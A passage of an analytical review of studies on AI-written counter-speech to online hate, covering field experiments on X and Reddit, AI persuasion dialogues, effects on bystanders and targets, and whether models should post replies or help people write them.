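In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2024) posted 753 replies under Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. For almost four weeks in August and September 2023, a classifier picked out hateful tweets, and the researchers randomly chose which ones to answer. GPT-4 wrote the replies, using a prompt that included the three most relevant articles from a library of 23. The account's profile said that it was a bot, although the prompt told GPT-4 that it was a Polish person aged about 20 to 30.

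The main outcome was

engagement = new likes / new views

over the following days. For tweets that started a thread and got at least ten new views, engagement averaged 0.0346 without a reply and 0.0266 with one. That is a fall of 23%, or eight fewer likes per thousand views (p = 0.027).

This was one of four results, and the other three were not statistically significant. Among thread-starting tweets with at least 100 new views, engagement fell by 8%. Among tweets that were replies, it rose by 8% for those with at least ten new views and fell by 16% for those with at least 100. Multiplying the one significant p-value by four, a simple correction for testing four sets of tweets, raises it to 0.11. Podolak and colleagues also report a smaller p-value, 0.003, but they calculated it by resampling only the unanswered tweets and treating the average for the answered ones as exact.

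The human checks may also have made the two groups different. Reviewers removed wrongly flagged tweets from both groups. They also dropped 168 tweets from the reply group because GPT-4's draft was poor, off-topic or false, but they didn't drop the equivalent tweets from the control group. GPT-4's drafts were often off-topic when tweets had videos, images or links, and those tweets may attract a different number of likes from plain-text ones.

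Even a clear fall in engagement wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind. Readers may still agree with a tweet about refugees but hesitate to like it once someone has objected underneath, and the tweet's author may never have read the objection.

Engagement can also fall because more people see the tweet. Suppose a tweet has 35 likes from 1,000 views, an engagement of 0.035. If the bot's reply starts an argument and 300 more people view the tweet without liking it, engagement drops to 0.027, although nobody has withdrawn a like. Podolak and colleagues considered this possibility, but the typical answered tweet gained slightly fewer new views than the typical unanswered one (78 against about 88), so extra views probably don't explain their result.

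Other users did argue more when the bot replied, though. On thread-starting tweets with at least ten new views, they wrote about eight replies per thousand views when the bot had answered and three when it hadn't. The researchers didn't analyse whether these users sided with the refugees or with the tweet. Other users' replies per view rose 24% more when the bot linked to a source than when it didn't, but likes per view were about the same.

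A newer experiment has the same limitation. *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, by Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of AI replies to pro-Russian posts on X. The trial, which was still running when they wrote, counts likes, reposts and views, so it can show whether replies slow a post's spread but not whether they persuade its author.

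### Five groups on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, followed the posters themselves. In June and July 2024 they searched X for posts containing slurs and words such as "muslim", "zionist" and "parasite", and checked by hand which posts were hateful. They analysed 2,664 users, whom they had randomly assigned to five groups. One group got no reply. The others got one of these:

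- **Generic empathy**, one of five stock messages asking the poster to consider other people's feelings.
- **Generic warning**, one of five stock messages about the risks to the poster, such as "Employers, family members, and friends may see what you post online."
- **Contextualised empathy**, a reply that Meta's Llama 3, in its version with 70 billion parameters, wrote for that particular post.
- **Contextualised warning**, also by Llama 3. To a poster who had cursed Islam, it wrote that such speech can lead to violence against Muslims and can damage the poster's reputation.

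The replies came from accounts that looked like ordinary people's. Two weeks later, the researchers checked whether each user had deleted the original post. They also counted how many hateful posts the user had made since the reply and compared the average toxicity of the user's posts before and after it.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
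| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Contextualised empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Contextualised warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The researchers then adjusted for differences between users, such as the age of their accounts and how much hate they had posted before. Four differences were statistically significant:

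- Users who got a generic warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than those who got no reply (p = 0.022).
- Users who got a contextualised warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got a generic one (p = 0.032).
- Users who got contextualised empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post than those who got no reply (p = 0.035).
- Toxicity rose by 2.80 points more after contextualised empathy than after generic empathy (p = 0.048).

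### Did the AI replies backfire?

Only the result on deletion supports the word "backfire", which suggests that an AI reply is worse than no reply. The human-written generic empathy messages did almost as badly, lowering deletion by 2.62 points (p = 0.055), and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two kinds of empathetic reply. If empathy did make people keep their posts up, it did so whether a person or a model wrote the reply. The numbers are also small. With groups of equal size, about 38 people deleted their post in the control group and about 20 in the contextualised empathy group.

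Users who got the AI warning averaged more hateful posts than those who got the generic warning, but about as many as those who got no reply (9.16 against 9.07), and after adjustment that small difference reversed. Users who got contextualised empathy averaged 8.18, nearly as few as those who got the generic warning but not significantly fewer than those who got no reply. VOX-Pol's *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, a summary for people who work against extremism, reports that the AI replies were "associated with an increase in hate posts", which is easy to misread as an increase over no reply.

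The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. Four kinds of reply and three outcomes make 12 comparisons with the control group. Comparing contextualised with generic replies, for two strategies and three outcomes, adds six. If no reply had any effect and the 18 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. People disagree about which tests to count together, so the table shows three options: all 18 tests, tests of the same type (12 comparing replies with the control group, or six comparing reply types with each other), and tests of the same type on the same outcome (four or two, respectively).

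| Result | Original p | All 18 tests | Same type | Same type and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning against no reply, hateful posts | 0.022 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Contextualised against generic warning, hateful posts | 0.032 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Contextualised empathy against no reply, deletion | 0.035 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Contextualised against generic empathy, toxicity | 0.048 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

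No p-value stays below 0.05, even with the most lenient option. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which stops people from choosing a convenient outcome afterwards but doesn't reduce the number of tests.

Bonferroni is a strict correction, and chance would usually produce fewer than four significant results in 18 independent tests. But these tests overlap, because the first two results in the table both depend on the low average in the generic warning group. If that group happened to include more people who were about to calm down anyway, the generic warning would look good and the contextualised one would look bad by comparison.

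One classifier counted hateful posts and another, Perspective API, scored toxicity, so two of the three outcomes include the errors such tools make with quoted slurs and implicit hate. Bär and colleagues looked at no more than the latest 100 posts per user for each two-week period. For someone who posts 20 times a day, that covers only the last five days, so an angry outburst right after the reply would be missing. Deletion, the third outcome, doesn't depend on a classifier, and both kinds of empathy did worst on it.

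A further analysis weakens the case against contextualised warnings. The difference between the two kinds of warning was no longer significant (p = 0.107) when the researchers allowed the effects to differ between subscribers to X Premium, the paid version of the site, and non-subscribers. Subscribers who got contextualised empathy did post significantly more hate than non-subscribers who got it (p = 0.012), but testing this added still more comparisons, which makes it more likely that some result is significant by chance.

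The paper has not changed since November 2024, and Bär and colleagues' research centre lists it as a preprint. It gives weak evidence that tailored AI replies do worse than stock ones, and very little evidence that they do worse than no reply. It also gives no good evidence that they help, which matters more to anyone considering funding them.

### Why tailored replies might do worse

If tailored replies really do worse, it may be because posters recognised the AI. Bär and colleagues suggest that people dislike empathy from a machine and may feel deceived when they notice it. But nobody asked the posters what they had noticed, and a suspicious reader could easily have taken the stock messages for a chatbot's too. One of them ends, "Let's commit to kindness and build connections, not divisions."

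The platform has also changed. Hangartner and colleagues had some success with empathetic replies on Twitter in 2020 and 2021, and Bär and colleagues think X has since become more hostile. X also seems to intervene less now. Gennaro and colleagues lost about a tenth of their sample to suspensions within four weeks, whereas Bär and colleagues lost under 4% to suspensions and changed privacy settings combined, though over a shorter period. A more permissive platform could explain why empathy stopped working, but not any difference between AI and stock replies, because all five groups were using X during the same weeks.

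The model may have been too weak, since Llama 3 is more than two years old and current models write far better. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality, but GPT-4 is even older. Better writing might not be enough, since raters in the study by Cima and colleagues already liked replies from an even older Llama model.

The prompts seem a more likely cause. Bär and colleagues prompted Llama 3 to explain why the post was harmful and to warn the poster, in 30 to 40 words. The stock warnings mostly leave out the accusation and appeal to the poster's own interests, such as jobs and relationships. Under the comment about refugees and benefits, a stock warning would be that employers can see public posts. Llama 3 would probably first write that the comment spreads harmful stereotypes, which the poster could dispute.

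Some of the tailored warnings were also implausible. When someone called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite, Llama 3's reply mentioned "potential legal repercussions". A poster who knows nobody will sue has good reason to ignore the rest of the message.

The experiment therefore changed several things at once. The tailored messages had a different author from the stock ones, referred to the post and accused the poster more directly. Researchers could separate the effects of these changes by adding tailored replies written by people and stock replies written by a model.

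### Conversations that changed beliefs

AI has done much better in conversations than in single replies. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers in conspiracy theories (over 2,000, according to MIT Sloan) to describe their theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them. After three rounds, belief had fallen by 19.4%, compared with 2.9% in a control group, and the effect was just as large two months later.

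Those participants had agreed to talk and had given their reasons first. Someone who posts hate on X gets an uninvited public objection from a stranger who has to guess their reasons. Whoever wrote the refugee comment might be thinking of a news story, a neighbour or their own rejected claim for benefits, and each would need a different answer.

The evidence the AI supplies also seems to matter. *Just the Facts* links larger drops in belief to factual argument rather than to rapport, storytelling or empathy.

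Some conspiracy theories are a form of hate. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested AI chatbot conversations with 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 16%, according to *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), a press release from ADL, a Jewish civil rights group that supported the study. Favourability toward Jews rose by 25% among participants who initially viewed them unfavourably.

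Facts seem to help less when the prejudice doesn't rest on one false claim. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of conversation with a small open model from OpenAI in Britain and Kenya. The model corrected misconceptions about refugees in one, interviewed participants about their views in another, and encouraged empathy in a third. In the fourth, a role-play, participants imagined leaving home or reaching a border and described their thoughts and feelings.

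In the first British experiment, with 554 people, the role-play raised willingness to support refugees by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. The empathetic conversation raised it by 3.6 points, while the factual one had no significant effect. In Kenya, with 250 people, the role-play added 12.6 points and the factual conversation 6.9. General perceptions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seem, didn't change significantly in either country.

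These effects may not last. In a third experiment, again with 554 people in Britain, the role-play's effect on support was 7.7 points immediately afterwards and 5.9 points after two weeks, when it was no longer significant (p = 0.118). Bashardoust and colleagues note that this experiment had less power to detect an effect. The British participants also leaned slightly left on average, and many had probably never posted hate, so the result is weak evidence of how the person who wrote the refugee comment would respond to playing a refugee for twelve rounds.

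Other recent studies also found that conversations changed some things and not others:

- Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had 658 white Americans talk to GPT-4o for five rounds. When the model presented Latin American immigrants as fellow Americans, participants saw them less as a separate group and were more willing to help them, but their measured behaviour didn't change significantly.
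- In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who heard opposing arguments from an AI softened their view on the issue they had discussed, but not on three other issues. A person who stops believing that refugees come for benefits may therefore keep other prejudices.

### Private chats with people who post abuse

All of these conversations took place in studies that people had signed up for. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on Reddit users whose comments had been removed by moderators or automatic filters and rated as toxic by Perspective API. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited users of seven large forums to chat privately with an AI. They didn't pay anyone, and 893 people (12% of those invited) agreed. They randomly assigned some of these people to a control group that got no chat.

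The first chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many became defensive or found the bot condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" The researchers then wrote gentler versions that asked about online conversations in general, or about something the person wasn't proud of. The share of conversations with hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. But only 9% of people accepted the gentler invitation, compared with 20% for the blunter one.

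Some people were open with the bot. One said he was lonely, and that when strangers rejected him online he answered with anger he had been holding in. Others thanked the bot for its advice and promised to be less toxic.

But in the four weeks after the removed comment, people who had chatted with any of the five bots were not significantly less toxic than the control group, and moderators were about as likely to remove another of their comments. People whose conversations had been reflective didn't improve more than the others.

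The people who had good conversations with the bot may have been insincere, or they may have meant what they said and slipped back into old habits. Foote and colleagues favour another explanation, that these people rarely posted abuse in the first place and so had little room to improve. Users with more toxic histories were more likely to be hostile to the bot.

The trial could have missed a small benefit, because each group had only about 100 to 170 people on average. But the researchers still found no significant effect when they combined the bot groups and compared the control group with everyone who had been offered a chat.

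## What does counter-speech do for bystanders and targets?

Counter-speech might be worth writing even if it never changed the people who post hate speech, because far more people read a hateful comment than write one. But there is less evidence about readers than about posters. A few experiments have asked bystanders what they would do after seeing a reply, and the reply hardly changed most of the answers. The few experiments with people from the attacked group found that a reply did little to reduce the harm.

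### Three possible benefits

Suppose 400 people read the comment about refugees and benefits. Ten "like" it, and 300 disagree but say nothing. Anyone looking at the thread sees ten people in favour and nobody against, and may conclude that most of the town agrees.

A reply to a hateful comment shows readers that at least one person objects. This could change what they believe about descriptive norms (what people in a group usually do or think) and injunctive norms (what the group considers acceptable). To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the thread with or without the reply, then ask both groups how many readers they think agree with the comment and whether they think people in that community find such comments acceptable.

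A reply may also encourage others to speak. People who think they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller. Researchers call this the spiral of silence. To test whether a reply counters it, they would have to count the comments, likes and reports people make after seeing one. Asking people what they would do is easier but less reliable, because saying "I would report this" takes no effort or courage.

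Refugees who see the thread may learn from a reply that they are not alone. To measure this, researchers would have to ask refugees how threatened and supported they feel, and would ideally also check whether they still comment on the newspaper's page a month later.

Two field experiments described earlier provide some evidence about bystanders' behaviour. Racist tweets in the perspective-taking experiment and anti-Ukrainian tweets in the Polish one got fewer likes when someone had replied, though neither result stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. The studies below mostly measure intentions and opinions instead.

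### A bot that everyone knew was a bot

In *Echoes of Norms* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested how bystanders react to Civilbot, a bot that answers hateful posts. They took 27 posts attacking people for their gender, race, region or occupation from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. GPT-5 wrote the replies in advance, using eight strategies that combined three choices:

- a question or a statement
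- a friendly or a critical tone
- an appeal to reason, such as facts or a contradiction in the post, or to emotion, such as support for the target

In reply to the refugee comment, a friendly question that appeals to reason might be, "Did you know that most refugees stay in a country next to the one they fled?" A critical statement that appeals to emotion might be, "It's heartless to say this about people who have lost their homes."

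The researchers recruited 58 people through the messaging app WeChat and analysed the answers of 52, after using five for a pilot and dropping one who didn't finish. The 52 were aged 18 to 27, and most were undergraduates. All had said they were interested in sensitive issues and active online, but usually stayed silent when they saw hate. Each chose eight hateful posts on a copy of the Zhihu site. Under each post, Civilbot replied with a different strategy, in random order. Participants answered questions after reading the post and again after reading the reply. A label next to the bot's name showed that it belonged to the platform.

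Participants found Civilbot fairly credible (3.33 out of 5) and mostly agreed with it (3.31), but rated the strength of its reasons only 2.84. Many called its replies formulaic, shallow or off-topic. One complained of "a detached piece of advice" that didn't answer the post.

Appeals to reason scored about 0.4 standard deviations (SD) higher than appeals to emotion on argument quality and about 0.5 SD higher on acceptance of the reply. The advantage in quality was largest, about 0.7 SD, when the tone was friendly and was not significant when the tone was critical. Friendly emotional questions did especially badly and got the fewest likes.

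The Twitter experiment in which empathetic replies led posters to delete tweets doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it measured what posters did and its replies appeared to come from people. Some of Civilbot's readers objected to emotional language because a machine was using it. One dismissed its "I stand with…" messages as empty typing and added, "If a real person says it, I believe they mean it." The study had no group that saw the same replies under a person's name, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to the label.

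After reading the replies, participants were only slightly more confident that they could answer hate and only slightly more willing to join in. None of the three choices significantly affected these increases. Everyone saw a reply to every post, so the increases might have happened without the replies, for instance because people had calmed down or thought about the post for longer.

### Why good and bad replies can have the same effect

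The interviews suggest why participants' average intention to speak barely changed. Participants described four reactions to Civilbot, two that made them more inclined to speak and two that made them less inclined.

| | More inclined to speak | Less inclined to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Civilbot did well | Its argument gave them ideas for a comment of their own | It had already made the point, so a "like" was enough |
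| Civilbot did badly | They wanted to correct or add to what it wrote | If an AI couldn't answer the post, they doubted that they could |

One participant thought the subject of a post attacking nurses didn't concern them until Civilbot's reply reminded them of what nurses did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Another wanted to comment because the bot had "missed the point". A third, reading a post that called Asian Americans weak, reasoned that the AI knew more about the subject than they did and had still replied badly, so they had no idea what to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who are confident in their own arguments step in after a poor reply, while less confident people withdraw.

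If these reactions are common, a developer can't assume that a better reply will lead more people to comment. An excellent machine reply to the refugee comment might get 200 likes and no further comments. Whether that is good depends on the aim. The likes would show readers that the poster is outnumbered, and people who fear an argument could safely add one. But a refugee might have preferred five clumsy comments from neighbours, who might have written them if the bot hadn't replied.

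Participants also disagreed with Civilbot's choice of posts. One said that rebutting an opinion with little hostility in it could feel "like attacking someone". Many preferred deletion or a ban for extreme posts, and some wanted the bot to answer only posts getting a lot of attention. Some readers could easily find the refugee comment too mild to deserve an official rebuke.

The study recorded some behaviour, since participants could like Civilbot's replies or write their own, but this was on an imitation website with a researcher present. At least one person stayed silent because of the lack of privacy. The reactions in the table are people's own accounts of what moved them, from a small group of young adults who already opposed hate. They are useful as hypotheses, but they don't show how often each reaction happens on a real platform.

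### Does a polite reply let everyone else off the hook?

The Civilbot study had no group that saw hate without a reply. An earlier British experiment included one, although its replies appeared to come from ordinary users rather than a machine. Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling hate speech online*, recruited 250 adults in July 2022 and analysed the answers of 246. Each read a Twitter thread in which one user answered another's post with anti-Chinese abuse. Four groups also saw a third user respond to the abuse, and a fifth group saw no response. Everyone then rated how likely they were to do each of eight things, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings for three.

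| Response in the thread | Report the abuse | Comfort the person attacked | Ignore it and keep browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 2.52 | 3.62 |
| Educating the poster | 3.22 | 2.76 | 4.10 |
| Calling on others to act | 3.71 | 2.76 | 3.45 |
| Changing the subject | 3.60 | 2.76 | 4.16 |
| Abusing the poster | 3.30 | 2.34 | 3.94 |

Overall, the responses didn't change what people intended to do. The researchers found one of the nine effects they had predicted: people who saw a third user change the subject were more inclined to ignore the abuse (p = 0.007). They may have concluded that this user didn't think the abuse was serious.

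The group that saw the educational response, the kind most counter-speech generators produce, was almost as inclined to ignore the abuse as the group that saw the change of subject. Jia and Schumann didn't plan to test this difference, but a rough calculation from their averages gives a p-value of about 0.02. With so many possible comparisons, that could easily be chance. It would also fit the Civilbot interviews, in which some people felt that a good reply meant they didn't need to step in.

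The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects in either direction. With about 50 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 SD or more, whereas replies in the Twitter experiments changed posters' behaviour by 0.1 or 0.2 SD. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 SD would require about 390 people per group.

The answers also show that stated intentions are unsteady. Participants rated the eight actions twice, the second time after being reminded that their answers were confidential. After the reminder, they said they were more likely to educate the poster and less likely to side with him, whereas more candid answers should have made them look less helpful. Perhaps the reminder made them think harder, or just made them more aware of how their answers looked.

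Jia and Schumann acknowledge that studies of real conversations on Twitter and Facebook have been more encouraging, finding that people post more counter-speech after someone else has. These studies record what people did, but a hateful comment that angers one person will often anger several, so the later replies might have come without the first. The studies also don't count people who reported the post, sent the target a private message or scrolled past.

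### AllyGPT: writing a reply for a bystander

If people stay silent because they can't find the words, a model could draft the reply for them. Park (2026), in *Designing Psychologically Grounded Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Bystander-Based Cyberaggression Intervention*, tested whether psychological theory improves such drafts. The study used 1,000 aggressive posts from public datasets, about three-quarters of them aimed at groups, and compared three kinds of response:

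- Reddit's rule against harassment, repeated word for word under every post
- a reply from GPT-4o, which got only a one-sentence request for a bystander's response
- a reply from AllyGPT, which is GPT-4o with a much longer prompt

AllyGPT prompts the model to judge how uncivil the post is and whether it attacks a group or an individual. The model then combines up to five strategies: calling out the aggression, correcting false claims, comforting the target, advising the target to leave the conversation, and changing the subject. If a post contains threats, for example, the model should prioritize advising the target to leave.

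Three psychology graduate students rated the responses to 996 of the posts from 1 to 5, with one student rating each response.

| Would the response… | Reddit's rule | Plain prompt | AllyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| be popular with other users? | 3.50 | 4.14 | 3.98 |
| improve the discussion? | 3.81 | 4.16 | 3.89 |
| change the poster's behaviour? | 3.06 | 3.83 | 3.45 |

The plain prompt beat the theory-based one, AllyGPT, on all three questions. When the post was mildly uncivil, AllyGPT got higher average ratings for popularity and changing behaviour, but there were only 46 such posts. The study found no significant evidence that AllyGPT's relative performance depended on how uncivil the post was. In interviews, the students described the plain replies as gentle and inclusive, with a lot of "we" and "let's", and said that AllyGPT could sound argumentative.

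No bystander took part, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would post these drafts, or whether having a draft makes people more likely to speak up. The ratings measure perceived effectiveness and share the weaknesses of all such ratings.

The questions also put AllyGPT at a disadvantage. Two of its five strategies are meant for the target, but nobody rated whether a target would feel better. One student marked this focus as a fault, reasoning that the conversation couldn't improve unless the reply addressed the poster. That objection is sensible if the aim is to calm the thread, but not if it is to comfort the target.

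Some of AllyGPT's advice could still be bad for targets. Its reply to a racist joke about Black fathers included a suggestion that anyone affected "step away for a while". Under the refugee comment, following the same advice would mean that refugees leave their own town's newspaper page while the man who insulted them stays. A person who is getting threats may welcome the advice, but others could take it as a request to leave. Changing the subject is also a doubtful strategy, because it was the only response that clearly made people in the British experiment more inclined to ignore abuse.

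### What a reply does for the people under attack

The two papers that Obermaier and colleagues cite in the bidt report give little support to their claim that counter-speech can reduce the negative effects of hate on its targets.

For *I'll be there for you?* (2021, in print 2023), Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem analysed the answers of 328 Muslims living in Germany. Participants saw a newspaper's Facebook post about day-care centres that had stopped serving pork, followed by either a neutral comment or a hateful one that called Muslims "parasites". Some who saw the hateful comment also saw a factual reply that appealed to an open society, from either a non-Muslim called Mark or a Muslim called Malik.

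Participants rated how discriminated against, degraded, offended and threatened they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The hateful comment alone raised ratings by 0.91 points compared with the neutral one. The increase was 1.01 points with Mark's reply underneath and 1.08 with Malik's. Neither reply made a significant difference. Allowing for chance, Mark's reply could have lowered ratings by at most about 0.3 points, a third of the increase caused by the hateful comment alone.

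Seeing either reply did make participants less inclined to write a comment insulting non-Muslim Germans, by a little under 0.6 points (p = 0.04 for each). This supports another claim in the bidt report, that supportive messages make hostilities less likely to escalate. But the study measured intention, not behaviour, and the p-values are close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The change also isn't obviously a benefit to the targets, who may be just as hurt and only respond more politely. Participants' intention to answer with facts didn't change significantly.

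*'You Got My Back?'* (Van Houtven, Acquah and Obermaier, 2024) reports two experiments on minority members, one showing homophobic posts to 225 people and the other showing racist posts to 194. More severe hate made participants feel more threatened and more negatively portrayed, and participants who felt this way tended to be more hostile towards the majority or more intent on avoiding its members. Counter-speech was "largely ineffective" against these effects, except that a reply from a member of the majority could reduce the sense of threat when a racist post was fairly mild.

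That exception might apply to the refugee comment, which is also mild. An objection from a local with no refugee background may do more good there than it would against a call for violence. But this was one positive result among several tests, and a reply from a majority-group member had no such effect in the experiment on homophobic posts.

The evidence is limited to three experiments with about 750 people in total. All three measured people's feelings or intentions shortly after they read a staged exchange. The German experiment included only one reply, and its researchers suggest that several might be needed. A single objection to a hateful comment could even draw attention to how many people said nothing.

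The German experiment also didn't measure whether counter-speech makes targets feel supported, which is the benefit people most often claim for it. A refugee can feel less alone after reading a kind reply to the comment about benefits, even if the comment still feels just as insulting. The researchers recommend asking about perceived support in future studies.

### Targets who answer for themselves

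Targets are often among the bystanders. About half of the participants in the British experiment were Chinese or of mixed Chinese heritage, so the abuse they read was aimed at them. The paper doesn't report their answers separately, although targets may react differently from other bystanders. In an experiment by Pabian with 633 adults aged 18 to 25, participants who shared the characteristic under attack found the hate more offensive and reported a stronger intention to step in.

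Replying may also benefit the person who writes the reply. In *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024), 458 adults wrote responses to hateful posts. Those answering hate against their own group were generally more satisfied with their replies and thought them more effective, though that doesn't mean the replies worked better on anyone else. If replying gives targets some sense of control, a bot that always replies first could take that away.

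### If the target knows that a machine replied

In all three experiments on targets, the replies appeared to come from people. In the Civilbot study, they came from a labelled machine, but the study recruited participants as bystanders and didn't separately analyse those who belonged to a group under attack.

Its interviews suggest that people would react differently to a counter-speech bot. Some participants found the bot reassuring, and one said that its appearance in a racist thread showed that "normal human values still exist". Others found solidarity from a machine absurd. The bidt report warns that AI-written replies may seem robotic or lack empathy.

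The message "you are not alone" has a more basic problem when it comes from a bot. If a neighbour objects to the refugee comment, refugees learn that at least one neighbour is on their side, but if the platform's bot objects, they learn only what the platform considers acceptable. That may be worth knowing, but it isn't evidence of what their neighbours think unless people like the bot's reply. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing refugees the same reply under either a person's name or a bot's, and asking how many of the newspaper's readers they think would stand up for them.

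## Should a model post replies itself or help people write them?

A model that posts on its own can answer far more hateful posts than one that helps people write, but nobody checks its replies before strangers read them. Experienced counter-speakers mostly want help with the tasks surrounding a reply, such as finding posts worth answering, and want to keep control of the reply itself.

### Three ways to divide the work

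Suppose a refugee charity wants to answer comments like the one about refugees and benefits. It could run a bot that finds the comments and posts replies. It could have a model draft replies and ask a volunteer to edit, approve or discard each one. Or volunteers could write the replies themselves and use the model to look up asylum law or flag sentences that sound contemptuous.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the post | Who answers for mistakes | How many replies |
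|---|---|---|---|
| The model posts | A classifier, at a threshold the charity sets | The charity, though nobody there has read the reply | As many as the platform allows |
| A person approves drafts | The volunteer, or a classifier that fills a queue | The volunteer who approved it, and the charity | About 60 per person per day, at eight minutes each |
| The model coaches | The volunteer | The volunteer | About as many as the volunteer can write |

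Reviewers catch many bad replies before they are posted. In the Polish experiment, they rejected 18% of GPT-4's drafts, all of which a bot working alone would have posted.

But checking drafts is slow. Tonneau and colleagues' figures imply roughly 25,000 widely seen hateful tweets a day in eight languages. At eight minutes per draft, the time professionals needed in a study described below, answering them all would take about 420 people working eight-hour days. At one minute per draft, it would take 52. A charity with three volunteers will be tempted to speed up, and if they approve a draft every few seconds, the model is in effect posting replies itself, except that a person can be blamed for its mistakes.

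Users can also shift blame to the AI. One social media user told researchers that having an AI tool meant being able to "blame" the AI in the worst case. Obermaier and colleagues warn in the bidt report that people may accept a model's suggestions without thinking critically or feeling that the words are their own.

### What counter-speakers asked for

*Counterspeakers' Perspectives* combines interviews and a survey, both from mid-2023. The ten interviewees lived in six countries, including Ethiopia and Cameroon, and had systematically responded to hate for two to ten years. The survey covered 342 social media users, nearly all American.

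In the survey, 70% had responded to hate at some point, if only with a downvote, but just 8% did so frequently or all the time. People who had stayed silent could choose several reasons:

- 73% didn't think a response would have an impact.
- 31% didn't want to anger people or receive hateful messages.
- 22% didn't know what to say.
- 21% didn't have time.
- 17% knew what they wanted to say but not how to say it.

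A tool that drafts replies helps with the last three but not with the first, which is by far the most common. The experiments on posters suggest that these people are often right about any single reply. The tool also doesn't prevent retaliation, since, as one participant pointed out, the hateful answers would still arrive whoever had written the reply.

Facts were the most popular kind of help. Of the survey participants, 66% liked the idea of a bot that supplies relevant facts, and 58% thought a tool that suggests facts would be useful to them. Some were happy to hand over much more, including both detecting hate and replying to it.

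The experienced counter-speakers were more cautious. One spent up to two hours at a time looking for suitable threads and would have welcomed help with that. Others wanted tools to help their replies reach more people. But they worried about letting a machine speak for them. One said that if people found out a reply was automated, it would lose "all credibility". Another compared automated counter-speech to online petitions, which were once rare and now let people feel they have done their part. The counter-speaker from Cameroon doubted that models trained on Western data would understand hate there.

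They also valued the work itself. One described the other members of their group as friends and was touched that strangers would come to support a comment. A bot would remove the drudgery but also that reward, which matters because groups like #iamhere depend on members coming back.

The researchers recruited these ten people through an NGO that works on counter-speech, so the group was likely to value the human side of that work. People who had tried answering hate and given up might have asked for something different.

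### The people who reply most are wary of AI

*Behind the Counter* (Ping, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 458 American adults. Each participant wrote replies to three hateful posts, then answered questions about their motives, what deterred them and whether they would use a tool like ChatGPT. Nobody used AI during the survey, so it measures willingness to use such a tool, not the results of using one.

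Having been a target of online hate was the strongest predictor of how often people wrote counter-speech. The 182 people who had been targets wrote more when they wanted to confront someone or vent. The other 276 wrote more when they wanted to show their support for inclusion.

Former targets were also less willing to use AI. After adjustment for other differences, their willingness on a five-point scale was 0.30 points lower among people who had used ChatGPT and 0.43 points lower among people who hadn't. Among the 296 who had used ChatGPT, those motivated to stand up for themselves were less willing to use it for counter-speech, and those who wanted to signal inclusion were more willing.

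A writing assistant may therefore appeal mainly to allies. It could still be useful, since allies are the people who most often don't know what to say, but a charity shouldn't assume that the people under attack want one too.

People who doubted that they could write an effective reply were more open to AI, whether or not they had used it. People who feared retaliation were also more open to AI, but only among the 162 who had never used ChatGPT. This second finding is weak because the overall statistical model for that group was not significant (p = 0.138).

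When participants explained their answers in their own words, 71.7% gave a reason against using AI and 38.5% gave a reason for it, with some giving both.

| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Against: inauthentic or unethical | 33.0% |
| Against: lacks emotion or a personal touch | 26.0% |
| Against: unfamiliar or untrustworthy | 12.7% |
| For: quick and convenient | 24.7% |
| For: less emotional strain | 11.6% |
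| For: more knowledge or better wording | 2.2% |

Hardly anyone mentioned knowledge, although fact-finding tools were the most popular in the other survey. This may be because that survey gave people a list of tools to choose from, while this one left them to think of reasons themselves.

*Perceiving and Countering Hate* found that people with more experience of AI writing tools, and more openness to them, had less difficulty writing counter-speech. This doesn't show that the tools help, because people who find writing easy may be more willing to try new software. All this research also dates from the first two years of ChatGPT, and people who now use such tools every day may be less uneasy about them.

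### Do drafts save professionals any work?

Martone and colleagues tested draft replies on people whose job is to answer hate and falsehoods. They were interested in posts that are both hateful and false, such as one claiming that Canada wants to outlaw protests "against LGBTQ stuff". They checked 2,398 fact-checking articles by hand, kept 427 about claims that people could use against a marginalised group, and collected 280 short NGO texts that each rebut a myth. From these they wrote 108 hateful messages and matched each with a fact-checking article and relevant NGO material.

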